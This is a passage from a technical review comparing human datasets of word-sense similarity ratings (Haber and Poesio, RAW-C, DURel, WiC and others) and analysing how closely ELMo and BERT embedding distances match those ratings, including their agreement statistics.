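Haber and Poesio (2020) wrote their own sentences for *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*. They had noticed that ELMo's vector for a word changes with its position, its grammatical role and the length of the sentence, and were concerned that these changes would hide differences in meaning. They therefore kept every sentence short, made the target word its subject, and chose a context that points to one sense without naming it. "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" evokes the organisation, "The newspaper got wet from the rain" the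 object, and "The newspaper wasn't very interesting" the content. Each sense has two such sentences, so sentences can be paired within a sense as well as across senses.

Mechanical Turk workers saw two sentences with the target word highlighted and moved a slider between "completely different meaning" and "completely the same meaning", which gave a score from 0 to 1. They earned 70 cents for a questionnaire of 20 pairs. The first study covered ten polysemous words, and Haber and Poesio extended the set in 2021 to 28 nouns that follow regular patterns, such as an animal and its meat ("chicken", "lamb") or a container and its contents ("glass", "bottle"). Some of these nouns, such as "magazine", also have an unrelated meaning (part of a rifle).

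To catch careless workers, each questionnaire in the 2021 study included two pairs with obvious answers. One pair used "mole" for the digging animal in two nearly identical sentences. The other paired a fashion "model" with the "seal" on a letter. Haber and Poesio discarded the whole questionnaire if the worker rated the first pair below 0.7 or the second above 0.2. They collected 8,980 new judgements and discarded more than a third of them. Together with the judgements kept from the first study, this left 5,862, an average of 16.5 per pair.

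This filter removes random clickers, but it also removes careful people who avoid the ends of the slider and, for example, give unrelated words 0.25. The remaining raters tend to use the extremes, which probably widens the gap between ratings for same-sense and homonymous pairs. Researchers also have to judge how strict the filter should be. In the first study, Haber and Poesio collected 20 responses to each of 15 questionnaires, or 300 submissions. They removed 51 of them under one rule and, in a second paper that seems to use the same submissions, only 9 under a looser rule.

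The 2021 averages were 0.89 for same-sense pairs, 0.73 for polysemous pairs and 0.17 for homonymous pairs, but ratings of polysemous pairs varied widely between words. In the first study, which reports scores out of 100, pairs of different senses averaged 96 for "door" (the panel and the opening), 78 for "newspaper" and 60 for "construction". The differences also follow patterns. "Magazine" has the same three related senses as "newspaper", and the ratings of the two words' sense pairs had a correlation of 0.89.

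Invented sentences do not always convey the sense they were written for. Raters gave a similarity of only 48 out of 100 to two sentences that Haber and Poesio wrote for the same sense of "glass", so they evidently did not read the sentences as intended.

### Joining two senses in one sentence

Raters who see two highlighted words know that the study is about the words' meanings. Haber and Poesio's second measure is less direct. It uses co-predication, a test that applies two descriptions to a single mention of a word. "Lunch was delicious but took forever" works even though "delicious" describes the food and "took forever" describes the event. "The match burned my fingers but ended without a winner" doesn't work because the two meanings of "match" are unrelated. Linguists have traditionally used this test to separate polysemy from homonymy.

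Haber and Poesio (2020), in *Assessing Polyseme Sense Similarity through Co-predication Acceptability and Contextualised Embedding Distance*, joined short sentences so that a single use of a word had to carry two senses. They didn't highlight the target word, and workers rated the acceptability of each combined sentence with a slider. Some polysemous words fail this test. For example, "The newspaper fired its editor and got wet" sounds odd, although the organisation and the paper object are related senses. The least similar polysemous senses were rated about as unacceptable as homonyms, so the test would have led to their being misclassified as homonyms.

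In the larger 2021 set, acceptability averaged 0.83 when both halves used the same sense, 0.64 for polysemous combinations and 0.41 for homonymous ones. The order is the same as for the similarity ratings, but the range is much narrower. Haber and Poesio found a correlation of 0.70 between the two measures. Some of the remaining difference is presumably because a joined sentence can sound awkward for reasons unrelated to the target word. They also filtered less strictly here, excluding a questionnaire only if it failed both of its test items.

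### Arranging senses on a screen

Rating every pair takes a long time for a word with many senses. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, had people place all the senses of a word on a two-dimensional canvas, with related senses close together and unrelated ones far apart. Each sense came with its WordNet definition and an example sentence. Placing seven senses this way gives all 21 pairwise distances.

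In the experiment, 105 undergraduates each arranged the senses of 14 words from a set of 32. Some people spread the senses across the whole canvas and others use a corner of it, so Nair and colleagues divided every distance by the largest one in the same trial. If a participant puts three senses of "table" 120, 360 and 400 pixels apart, the distances become 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Every word needed at least three senses because with two, the only distance would always be 1. They then averaged the rescaled distances for each word over 21 to 37 people.

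Rescaling makes participants' distances comparable but hides how closely related a word's senses are overall. If all of a word's senses are closely related, its two least related senses still end up at a distance of 1, just like the two meanings of a homonym. Distances are therefore much less meaningful between words than within a word. Because the canvas is flat, participants also can't place four senses equally far from one another, even if they think the senses are equally related. The data also can't test the triangle rule that Erk and colleagues examined, because points on a screen always satisfy it.

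Nair and colleagues gave every participant the same six words, among others, which let them compare each person with the average of the others. Each participant's rank correlation with that average had to be at least 0.4, a level that about 8% of people would reach by placing senses at random. Two words also appeared twice, and a participant's two arrangements had to correlate at 0.2 or more, which random placement achieves about 30% of the time. The researchers excluded ten participants who did not meet these criteria. In the remaining data, people placed homonymous senses farther apart than polysemous ones, although the researchers themselves had classified the pairs.

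### Changing one word at a time

Trott and Bergen built RAW-C from words that psychologists had used in earlier experiments on ambiguity. Each word has four sentences, two for each of two meanings, and in most cases only one word changes between them:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

The four sentences for each word make six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses, so the 112 words yield 672 pairs. Each word has the same part of speech and inflection in all four sentences. According to the dictionaries that Trott and Bergen consulted, 38 of the words are homonymous and 74 are polysemous.

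The raters were psychology, cognitive science and linguistics students who took part for course credit. Each saw one randomly chosen pair of uses for each word and rated how related they were on a five-point scale from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). Raters also answered questions meant to screen out automated responses, such as which item in a list is not a place to swim. As an attention check, they rated a pair of identical sentences and a pair that used "rose" as a flower and as a verb. Four of the 81 participants failed these checks, leaving 77 participants and about 13 ratings per pair.

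The median rating was 4 for same-sense pairs, 2 for polysemous pairs and 0 for homonymous pairs. Polysemous pairs varied most, from close ones such as the pet chicken and the roast chicken to distant ones such as a desperate act and a magic act.

Polysemous senses look much farther apart in RAW-C than in Haber and Poesio's ratings, where they averaged 0.73 out of 1. Haber and Poesio point to the choice of words. All of theirs follow regular patterns, such as "chicken" for both the bird and its meat, whereas many of RAW-C's have metaphorical senses. The average for polysemy therefore depends on which polysemous words a researcher picks. The wording of the question probably doesn't explain the difference. RAW-C asks about relatedness and the slider about similarity, and a bird and its meat are more obviously related than similar, so the wording should have raised the RAW-C ratings if anything.

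### From four-point ratings to graphs

Historical linguists also use such ratings to find out whether a word has changed its meaning. Schlechtweg, Schulte im Walde and Eckmann (2018), in *Diachronic Usage Relatedness (DURel)*, proposed a way to do this without a list of senses. Raters judge the relatedness of pairs of uses from older and newer texts. If they consistently rate uses from different periods as less related than uses from the same period, the meaning has probably changed. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), a critique of a benchmark for detecting such changes, calls the DURel framework particularly influential.

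The scale has four points, each of which corresponds to a category from linguistic theory:

| Rating | Label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Identical | Same meaning |
| 3 | Closely related | Same sense, varied by context |
| 2 | Distantly related | Polysemy |
| 1 | Unrelated | Homonymy |

The scale has no midpoint, so a rater has to choose its upper or lower half, or answer "Cannot decide". The online version of the framework, described in *The DURel Annotation Tool* (Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues, 2023), also requires new raters to pass a short tutorial in which the software compares their answers with hidden correct ones.

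In *DWUG*, Schlechtweg, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2021) used the scale to collect about 100,000 judgements for 168 words in English, German, Swedish and Latin. They sampled up to 200 uses of each word. Since 200 uses make 19,900 pairs, raters judged only a fraction, in rounds. In the first round, they compared a small sample of uses, which the researchers then grouped. In later rounds, they mostly compared each remaining use with a member of every existing group. When two raters differed by two points or more, a third judged the pair. The researchers removed a use if more than half of its judgements were "Cannot decide".

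The result for each word is a word usage graph, in which every use is a point and a line between two points carries the median rating of that pair. To find senses, an algorithm subtracts 2.5 from each rating, which makes ratings of 3 and 4 positive and ratings of 1 and 2 negative. It then looks for the grouping $C$ with the lowest cost:

$$L(C) = \sum_{\substack{\text{positive lines}\\ \text{between groups}}} W' + \sum_{\substack{\text{negative lines}\\ \text{within groups}}} |W'|$$

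where $W'$ is the rating minus 2.5. Take three uses of "arm": a girl's arm, a man's arm and an arm of the sea. Suppose the raters give 4 to the two people's arms, 1 to the girl's arm and the sea, and, inconsistently, 3 to the man's arm and the sea. The shifted weights are 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. One group for all three uses costs 1.5, and three separate groups cost 2. Putting the two people's arms together and the sea on its own costs only 0.5, so the algorithm chooses that grouping, and the odd rating of 3 does no harm. Errors mattered little on a larger scale too. When the team replaced a quarter of the English judgements with random ones, more than 80% of uses on average still landed in the right group.

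The individual ratings are as useful as the groups for testing embeddings, because they supply thousands of sentence pairs in several languages. Two raters who judged the same pair gave the same answer in 61–69% of cases, depending on the language, and differed by more than one point in fewer than 5%. Raters in a trial found it hard to compare two Latin uses directly, so for Latin they compared each use with dictionary definitions instead.

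### Yes/no labels and pairs of different words

Two widely used datasets look similar but measure something else. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context dataset, which has thousands of sentence pairs with a shared word, each labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, VerbNet (a database of English verbs) and Wiktionary, and the labels come automatically from these sources. People only checked samples, and *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) reports that they got 80.5% right.

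Agreement on yes/no judgements would have been lower if Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had not removed pairs whose WordNet senses were very close. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) cites an agreement of 80% for the pairs they kept and 57% for those they removed, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A graded scale is most useful for the pairs people disagree on, since a rater can answer 3 out of 5 instead of guessing. The yes/no format also doesn't specify how small a difference counts as a new meaning. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) notes that a model gets no list of senses and has to set that threshold itself.

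CoSimLex, by Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019), uses graded ratings, but of two different words. Raters might judge how similar "beach" and "seashore" are in one passage and then in another. *Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages* (2021) describes two scores for models: how well they predict the change in similarity between the passages, and how well they predict the ratings themselves. The dataset has 340 English word pairs and smaller sets in Croatian, Slovene and Finnish, for a total of 1,174 ratings. These ratings can be used to test whether a model adjusts a word's meaning to its context, but not whether it separates two senses of one word.

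### Two measures of agreement

Haber and Poesio report an agreement of 0.62 for similarity and 0.34 for acceptability, and Trott and Bergen report 0.79 for RAW-C. These figures come from different formulas, so they don't show that the students agreed more than the crowd workers.

Haber and Poesio use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

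$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is usually the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whatever the item. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree on each item and about 0 if ratings of the same item are no closer than random pairs of ratings.

For each participant, Trott and Bergen computed the Spearman correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's ratings of the same pairs. These correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.88, with an average of 0.79. I'll call this measure "one against the rest".

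Unlike alpha, a Spearman correlation isn't affected by differences in how people use the scale. Suppose one rater gives three sentence pairs 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the pairs identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But their ratings of each pair differ by 2, so $D_o$ is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0. The gap is smaller for the English word usage graphs, where Schlechtweg and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.69 between pairs of raters and an alpha of 0.61.

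One against the rest is also higher because averaging other people's answers cancels much of their noise. If all raters are equally reliable and make independent errors, and two of them correlate at $r$, then one rater's correlation with the average of $k$ others is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

The formula fits the ratings of Erk and colleagues well. In their second round, the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.62. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.76 between each rater and the average of the seven others, which matches the observed average. In the first round, where each rater had two others, the pairwise correlation was 0.55. The formula predicts 0.62, and the observed figure was 0.63.

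Applied backwards to RAW-C, where about 12 other people rated each pair, the formula turns 0.79 into a pairwise correlation of roughly 0.65. So two RAW-C raters probably agreed about as well as two raters in the other studies:

| Ratings | Raters per pair | Two raters (Spearman) | One against the rest (Spearman) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage similarity, first round | 3 | 0.55 | 0.63 | |
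| Usage similarity, second round | 8 | 0.62 | 0.76 | |
| DURel, German | 5 | 0.66 | | |
| Word usage graphs, English | about 2 | 0.69 | | 0.61 |
| RAW-C | about 13 | 0.65 (estimate) | 0.79 | |
| Slider, similarity | about 16 | | | 0.62 |
| Slider, acceptability | about 17 | | | 0.34 |

Agreement also depends on the items being rated. *A Wind of Change* (2019) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.66 for the original German DURel ratings and 0.88 for SURel, a sister dataset that used the same procedure and number of pairs to compare everyday and specialist uses of words. Perhaps specialist senses are easier to tell from everyday ones. A set with many identical and many unrelated uses generally produces higher agreement than one made up of subtle cases.

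### What it means for a model to match human agreement

Researchers often compare how well a model's scores correlate with human ratings to how well people agree with each other. For RAW-C, a model with a correlation of 0.79 would predict the average rating as well as a typical participant does.

This agreement level is a useful reference point but not an upper limit for models, because an individual's answers are noisy and a model's need not be. Under the same assumptions as before, the average of 13 ratings is reliable enough that a perfect model would reach about 0.98. The agreement level also depends on the number of raters. It rose from 0.63 in Erk and colleagues' first round to 0.76 in their second, largely because more people contributed to the average. A model's score on one dataset should therefore be compared only with the agreement level for that dataset, in the same measure.

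A model could do well on RAW-C, as on the 138 noun-verb words, without following fine differences in meaning. Trott and Bergen found that two dictionary labels, one for same or different sense and one for homonymy or polysemy, explain 66% of the variance in the average ratings. That corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81, which is about the same as a typical participant's, though the participant figure is a Spearman correlation.

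### Which sentences and which raters

Some sentences from real text use words in ways that nobody can classify with confidence. When Schlechtweg and colleagues examined strong disagreements about five German words, most came from ambiguous sentences or unfamiliar meanings. One sentence describes a man with the hard gaze of an "abgebrüht" haddock, where "abgebrüht" can mean either "blanched" or "hard-nosed". A model that rates such a use differently from the average human rating isn't clearly wrong. Real sentences also differ in length, topic and grammar, all of which affect the embeddings.

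Invented sentences remove most of these problems, and if only one word changes, that word must be responsible for any difference in the ratings. However, they are less like ordinary language. Haber and Poesio object to pairs such as an ice cone and a traffic cone in RAW-C, because the added noun spells out the sense, which listeners normally have to work out for themselves when a word is polysemous. Trott and Bergen see controlled sentences as a complement to natural ones. I think controlled sentences are the better choice for a first test of whether embeddings reflect meaning, since a low correlation on natural text could have too many causes. But a high correlation on sentences like "He saw a furry bat" is weak evidence about how the model handles a newspaper paragraph.

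Crowd workers are cheap and quick to recruit, but their responses need strict checks. Haber and Poesio discarded more than a third of their new similarity judgements, while Trott and Bergen excluded 5% of their students and Nair and colleagues about 10%. The checks differed in strictness, so these rates are only a rough guide to how careful each group of participants was.

There is little evidence that experts would rate everyday words very differently from other people. Schlechtweg and colleagues report that, in the original DURel study, raters with and without a background in historical linguistics agreed well. The RAW-C ratings can also be compared with the judgements of professional lexicographers, whose dictionary entries supplied the labels. A simple classifier using only the students' average ratings could tell whether a pair had the same sense or different senses in 87% of cases,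 and whether a different-sense pair was homonymous or polysemous in 79%. Always guessing the more common answer would be right in 67% and 66% of cases. Expertise matters more for old texts, where raters have to know meanings no longer in use, and for Latin, which has no native speakers.

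## How well ELMo and BERT match ratings of related and unrelated senses

Li and colleagues compared a word's noun uses with its verb uses, so grammar may account for some of the distance they measured. Three other teams compared senses within one part of speech, such as "chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat. Nair and colleagues considered this kind of comparison a harder test for BERT.

The table gives BERT's correlation with human ratings in each study. The numbers of pairs in the last two rows follow from the regression statistics that Haber and Poesio published.

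| Study | What each score compares | Sentences | Pairs | BERT's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, 2020 | Mean vectors of two senses | Natural text | 189 | 0.57 (Spearman) |
| Trott and Bergen, 2021 | Two single uses | Invented, usually one word changed | 672 | 0.58 (Spearman) |
| Haber and Poesio, 2020 | Two single uses | Invented, short | 71 | 0.21 (Pearson) |
| Haber and Poesio, 2021 | Two single uses | Invented, short | 167 | 0.64 (Pearson) |

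The same researchers got 0.21 and 0.64 using the same model and overlapping materials. Much of the gap depends on which words they included.

### Mean vectors for each sense

Computing a mean vector for a sense requires many labelled uses of it. Nair and colleagues took theirs from SemCor, 235,000 words of running text that annotators had tagged with WordNet senses. For each use of a word, they summed its vectors from the last four layers of BERT-base, a combination that had worked well for identifying word senses. They averaged these sums over all uses of a sense and measured the cosine distance between the means for each pair of a word's senses. They then rescaled each word's distances so that its closest pair of senses scored 1 and its most distant pair 0, because they had also rescaled participants' arrangements of the senses on the canvas word by word.

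The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.565. Rescaling could create some correlation by itself, so Nair and colleagues also simulated groups of 29 participants who placed senses at random. The simulated arrangements had an average correlation of only 0.062 with BERT's distances.

The published 95% interval, 0.459 to 0.655, is what the Fisher transformation gives for 189 independent pairs, but these pairs are not independent. A word with seven senses supplies 21 of them, and each of its mean vectors affects six, while a word with three senses supplies only three. A few words with many senses therefore have a large influence on the result, and the interval is too narrow.

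For the noun "table", BERT's mean vectors for the piece of furniture and the place setting are close together, and the one for a table of data is far from both. Participants arranged the three senses the same way. The senses of the verb "cover" are all related, and their uses overlap in BERT's space, except for one metaphorical sense that is separate from the rest.

### Scoring by a classifier's mistakes

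As a measure that doesn't use cosine, Nair and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier for each word. The classifier learns a weight for every coordinate of the embedding and uses the weighted sums to predict the word's sense. They trained it on four fifths of the word's uses, tested it on the remaining fifth and repeated this until every use had been in a test set. Across 401 words, the average F1 score was 0.757, compared with 0.480 for guessing a sense at random.

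The measure is confusion, the fraction of one sense's uses that the classifier labels as another sense. Suppose the corpus has 40 uses of sense A and 50 of sense B, and the classifier labels 10 uses of A as B and 5 uses of B as A. The confusion is then 0.25 from A to B and 0.10 from B to A. If related senses are harder to tell apart, confusion should be higher for pairs that people consider more related.

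Twenty of the 32 words had enough labelled uses for this analysis. On these words, confusion correlated with participants' judgements at 0.649 and cosine at 0.518.

Confusion may do better partly because cosine uses every coordinate, including those that don't help to distinguish the word's senses. Suppose every use of two senses has 10 in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is 1 for sense A and −1 for sense B. The cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, so the senses look almost identical. A classifier can ignore the first coordinate and separate them perfectly by the second. Nair and colleagues also trained their classifiers with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful coordinates to zero.

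Another reason is that confusion depends on how widely the uses of each sense are scattered. Two pairs of senses can have the same cosine between their mean vectors, but a classifier makes more mistakes on a pair whose uses are mixed together than on one whose uses are tightly bunched around each mean.

The classifier also has an advantage over cosine because it learns from sense labels, although it never sees the relatedness judgements and so can't simply copy them. Confusion is also a less direct measure of similarity because, as Nair and colleagues point out, two senses could be closely related and still be easy to tell apart. "Chicken" is a likely example, since the bird and its meat are closely related but words like "roast" and "pecked" show which sense is meant.

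The gap between 0.649 and 0.518 is probably too large for another reason. Nair and colleagues used every entry of the confusion matrices, because confusion can differ between the two directions, but only one entry per pair for cosine. The 20 words have 150 pairs of senses, or 300 entries counting both directions. The published interval for 0.649 (0.592 to 0.700) is too narrow for 300 entries, so the calculation apparently also included the diagonal, which pairs each sense with itself. People's relatedness is always at its maximum there, and a classifier usually gets a sense right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Those entries would raise the correlation without measuring how related different senses are.

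Both measures did worse on words with high sense entropy, which Nair and colleagues define as

$$H = -\sum_s \frac{c_s}{c}\,\log\frac{c_s}{c}$$

where $c_s$ is the number of uses of sense $s$ in the corpus and $c$ is the total for the word. Entropy is zero if every use has the same sense, and it rises with the number of senses and with how evenly the uses are spread over them. The researchers counted values above 1.5 as high.

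| Measure | Nouns | Verbs | High entropy | Low or medium entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.487 | 0.623 | 0.345 | 0.570 |
| Confusion | 0.609 | 0.627 | 0.518 | 0.731 |

High-entropy words tend to have more senses, and ranking many pairs of similar senses is harder than picking out one distant sense from three. But the differences between groups are uncertain. Even if the 189 pairs were split evenly, which would make a difference easiest to detect, the cosine gap would be only 1.3 standard errors between verbs and nouns and 1.9 between the two entropy groups, both below the 1.96 needed for significance.

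### Single pairs of sentences

Trott and Bergen ran every RAW-C sentence through ELMo and BERT and measured the cosine distance between the target word's embeddings in the two sentences of each pair, such as "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". In both models, the distance was about 0.10 smaller on average for same-sense pairs than for different-sense pairs.

Across all 672 pairs, the distances had a Spearman correlation with the average relatedness ratings of −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo. Human agreement was 0.79, and the lowest figure for any participant was 0.55, so BERT would rank near the bottom among the participants.

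BERT's lead over ELMo is small. By Steiger's test, a difference of 0.05 on 672 pairs is significant only if the two models' rankings correlate with each other at about 0.65 or more, and Trott and Bergen don't report that correlation. They did find that each model's distances helped predict the ratings even when the regression already included the other's, so the two models are not interchangeable.

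### Distances compared with dictionary labels

Trott and Bergen also compared the models with a much simpler predictor, the two dictionary labels. A linear regression on both models' distances explained 37% of the variance in the average ratings. The labels alone explained 66%, and the distances and labels together explained 71%.

Adding the distances to the labels explained 5 more percentage points of the variance, so the labels already explain 32 of the 37 points that the distances explain alone. The labels explain another 34 points that the distances miss, which leaves 29 points unexplained. With 13 raters per pair, only about 4 of those 29 points should be noise in the ratings, so most of the unexplained variance consists of real differences in relatedness that neither the labels nor the distances capture.

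The same figures show roughly how well the models follow finer gradations of meaning. The labels leave 34% of the variance in the ratings unexplained, and the distances account for 5 of those 34 points, or about 15%. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.38 between distances and ratings with the labels held constant. So the models follow some differences between, say, closely related polysemous pairs like "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" and more distant ones like "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere", but most of their overall correlation comes from the coarser distinctions.

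The regression on distances consistently predicts too little relatedness for same-sense pairs and too much for homonymous pairs. Trott and Bergen suggest that people have something like mental categories that make uses of the same sense seem more alike and different senses seem less alike, whereas ELMo and BERT have no built-in senses.

However, any weak predictor would produce errors in this direction. Same-sense pairs had an average rating of 3.46 and different-sense pairs 1.31, and since there are twice as many different-sense pairs, the overall average is about 2.0. If the distances carried no information, the regression would predict 2.0 for every pair, which on average is 1.4 too low for same-sense pairs and 0.7 too high for different-sense pairs. Better distances reduce these errors but don't reverse them unless the prediction is nearly perfect. Polysemous pairs had a median rating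 of 2, close to the overall average, which would explain why the overestimate is clearest for homonyms.

The success of the labels doesn't settle whether people represent senses as categories, either. If people judged relatedness on a purely continuous scale and cosine distance were a noisy measure of it, the labels would still sort the pairs more accurately than the distances. The behavioural experiments that Trott and Bergen published in 2023 are better evidence about how people represent words.

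### Why a correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.64

In their first study, Haber and Poesio found a correlation of 0.21 between BERT-base's cosine similarities and the similarity ratings for ten polysemous words, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.077). ELMo's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.30.

Results varied widely between individual words. In a companion paper, Haber and Poesio report BERT correlations from −0.74 for "glass" to 0.90 for "lunch". None of BERT's ten correlations was significant, but each word had only 4 to 16 pairs, and with four pairs a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant. The result for "glass" may also be due to its sentences, which raters did not read as intended.

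Every model's results improved in the 2021 study, which also added BERT-large, a version of BERT with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. The Word2Vec baseline averages the static embeddings of all the words in a sentence. The table shows Pearson correlations with the similarity ratings and with the acceptability of sentences that combine two senses.

| Model | Similarity, 2020 | Acceptability, 2020 | Similarity, 2021 | Acceptability, 2021 |
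|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| ELMo | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| BERT-large | | | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Haber and Poesio give four reasons for BERT-base's jump. They dropped two proper nouns ("Hemingway" and "War and Peace") whose embeddings were unstable, collected new ratings for two words with noisy data, used many more words and included some homonyms. Their switch from BERT's output vectors in 2020 to the sum of its last four layers in 2021 probably helped too, since it raised the correlation with similarity ratings by about 0.06.

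The homonyms matter because a correlation depends on how widely the items vary. An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

| Pair | Human similarity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemous 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Polysemous 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Polysemous 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Polysemous 4 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polysemous 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Homonymous 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Homonymous 2 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

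For the five polysemous pairs alone, the Pearson correlation between the model's cosines and the human ratings is 0.07, so the cosines give almost no indication of which of these pairs are more similar. Adding the two homonymous pairs raises the correlation to 0.89, although the model ranks those two in the wrong order. To reach this higher correlation, the model only has to give unrelated meanings a lower cosine than related ones.

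The 2020 data suggest that something like this happened. No polysemous pair had an average similarity rating below 0.48, so the ratings covered only about the top half of the scale. Acceptability ratings of the same senses covered the whole scale, and BERT's correlation with them was 0.48, more than twice its correlation with the similarity ratings. Haber and Poesio concluded at the time that BERT might represent contexts better than word meanings. In 2021, with a wider range of similarity ratings, BERT-base matched similarity better than acceptability, which undermines that conclusion.

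It is possible to estimate how much the wider range contributed. If the spread of the ratings grows by a factor of $u$ and the same linear relation holds over the whole range, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$R = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The published regression coefficients imply that similarity ratings had 0.58 times the spread of acceptability ratings in 2020 and 1.44 times in 2021. If the spread of acceptability ratings stayed the same, the spread of similarity ratings was about 2.5 times as large in 2021. This would raise a correlation of 0.21 to roughly 0.47 without any improvement in the model, which accounts for more than half of the increase to 0.64. Better items and summing four layers could plausibly account for the rest.

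Including homonyms in the test is reasonable, because a good measure of sense similarity should give them low scores, and a test without them leaves out the easiest part of the task. But the larger correlation, 0.64, is mostly evidence that BERT can tell related from unrelated meanings. A correlation for the polysemous pairs alone would show how well BERT orders related senses, though Haber and Poesio don't give one for 2021.

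### Patterns shared by similar words

Another test in the 2021 study uses only the three related senses that "newspaper" and "magazine" share, so it is harder to pass by recognising homonyms. If a model represents these senses as people do, the similarities between them should follow the same pattern for both words.

Haber and Poesio listed the nine combinations of senses for each word and correlated the two lists. The correlation was 0.89 for human similarity ratings, 0.65 for BERT-large and 0.34 for ELMo. With nine combinations, neither model's correlation is significant. The human correlation is high partly because raters nearly always put the three combinations that pair a sense with itself at the top of the scale.

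"Newspaper" and "magazine" are also a favourable example. Across all 24 pairs of words with the same kind of polysemy, the average correlation was 0.44 for human similarity ratings, 0.28 for BERT-large and 0.14 for ELMo. So people's ratings follow shared patterns only loosely, and BERT-large's similarities follow them even more loosely. Animal words like "chicken" and "lamb" had consistent patterns, but drinks like "beer" and "wine", which can also mean a container of the drink, did not.

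BERT-large did better when the comparison was within a single word. For each word, its similarities correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.49 on average. People's similarity and acceptability ratings correlated at 0.54, so BERT-large matched the similarity ratings nearly as well as the acceptability ratings did.

Haber and Poesio also used an algorithm to group each word's sentences by the similarity of their BERT-large embeddings. It put the sentences for "magazine" into four clean groups, with the rifle part separate from the three publishing senses. For "newspaper", it separated sentences about the organisation from those about the object, but divided sentences about the content between the two groups. It worked well for animals and their meat and for meals as food or events, but it consistently grouped the drinks wrongly. The better of two settings for recovering the traditional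 senses gave an F1 score of 0.77. The researchers chose that setting using the same sentences, so the algorithm would probably do worse on new words.

In *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024) measured which properties of a noun change between contexts, whereas the similarity tests measure how far apart two senses are. They had 25 volunteers rate 25 nouns in 100 short phrases for how concrete they are and how strongly they involve each of the five bodily senses. "Book", for example, is more concrete in "open the book" than in "explain the book". They then tested how well several language models could predict the ratings. Models with contextual embeddings did better than static ones but still had much room for improvement. The study also responds to a criticism in Haber and Poesio's survey of polysemy, that computational work almost always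 assumes a separate representation for every sense.

### Whether BERT separates homonymy from polysemy

The studies appear to disagree on whether BERT puts homonymous meanings farther apart than polysemous senses. Nair and colleagues found that it does, and their classifiers had an F1 score of 0.992 on homonymous pairs and 0.752 on polysemous ones. Trott and Bergen found no reliable difference in RAW-C (p = 0.14) and described the models' ability to distinguish the two as marginal at best.

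The 2021 results of Haber and Poesio support the view that BERT separates them. The table shows average similarities, with the summed last four layers for the two BERT models:

| Measure | Same sense | Polysemous senses | Homonymous meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Word2Vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| BERT-base | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
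| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The difference between polysemous and homonymous pairs is significant for ELMo and both BERT models. BERT's cosines cover a much narrower range than the human ratings, but the relative position of polysemous pairs is similar. They are 22% of the way from same-sense pairs to homonymous ones in the ratings, 17% in BERT-large and 18% in BERT-base, although rounding makes the BERT figures imprecise.

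Trott and Bergen suggest that their result differs from that of Nair and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of sentences. SemCor's sentences come from real text, while in RAW-C often only one word indicates the sense. Natural sentences contain more clues, and averaging over many uses removes much of the variation between them. Unrelated meanings also tend to occur in texts about different subjects, so part of the distance between them may reflect the subject rather than the word's sense.

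However, Haber and Poesio also compared single pairs of invented sentences, and BERT still separated the two groups, so controlled sentences can't be the whole explanation. The amount of context might be the explanation, because their sentences indicate the sense with a whole predicate, such as "fired its editor in chief", instead of a single word like "furry".

The statistical test may also matter, because Trott and Bergen analysed ELMo's and BERT's distances together. In Haber and Poesio's data, the gap between polysemous and homonymous pairs is 0.05 for ELMo and 0.09 for BERT-base. If ELMo's gap is also smaller in RAW-C, including ELMo would have made a difference in BERT harder to detect. In any case, a p-value of 0.14 is not evidence that there is no difference.

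The choice of words explains less than it first seems to. RAW-C's metaphorical senses lower its ratings of polysemous pairs, but its homonyms are rated lower too, and the typical gap between the two groups is about half the scale in both datasets. The ratings of polysemous pairs vary more in RAW-C, however, so they overlap more with those of homonymous pairs. Haber and Poesio recommend reanalysing RAW-C with metaphorical and regular polysemy separated.

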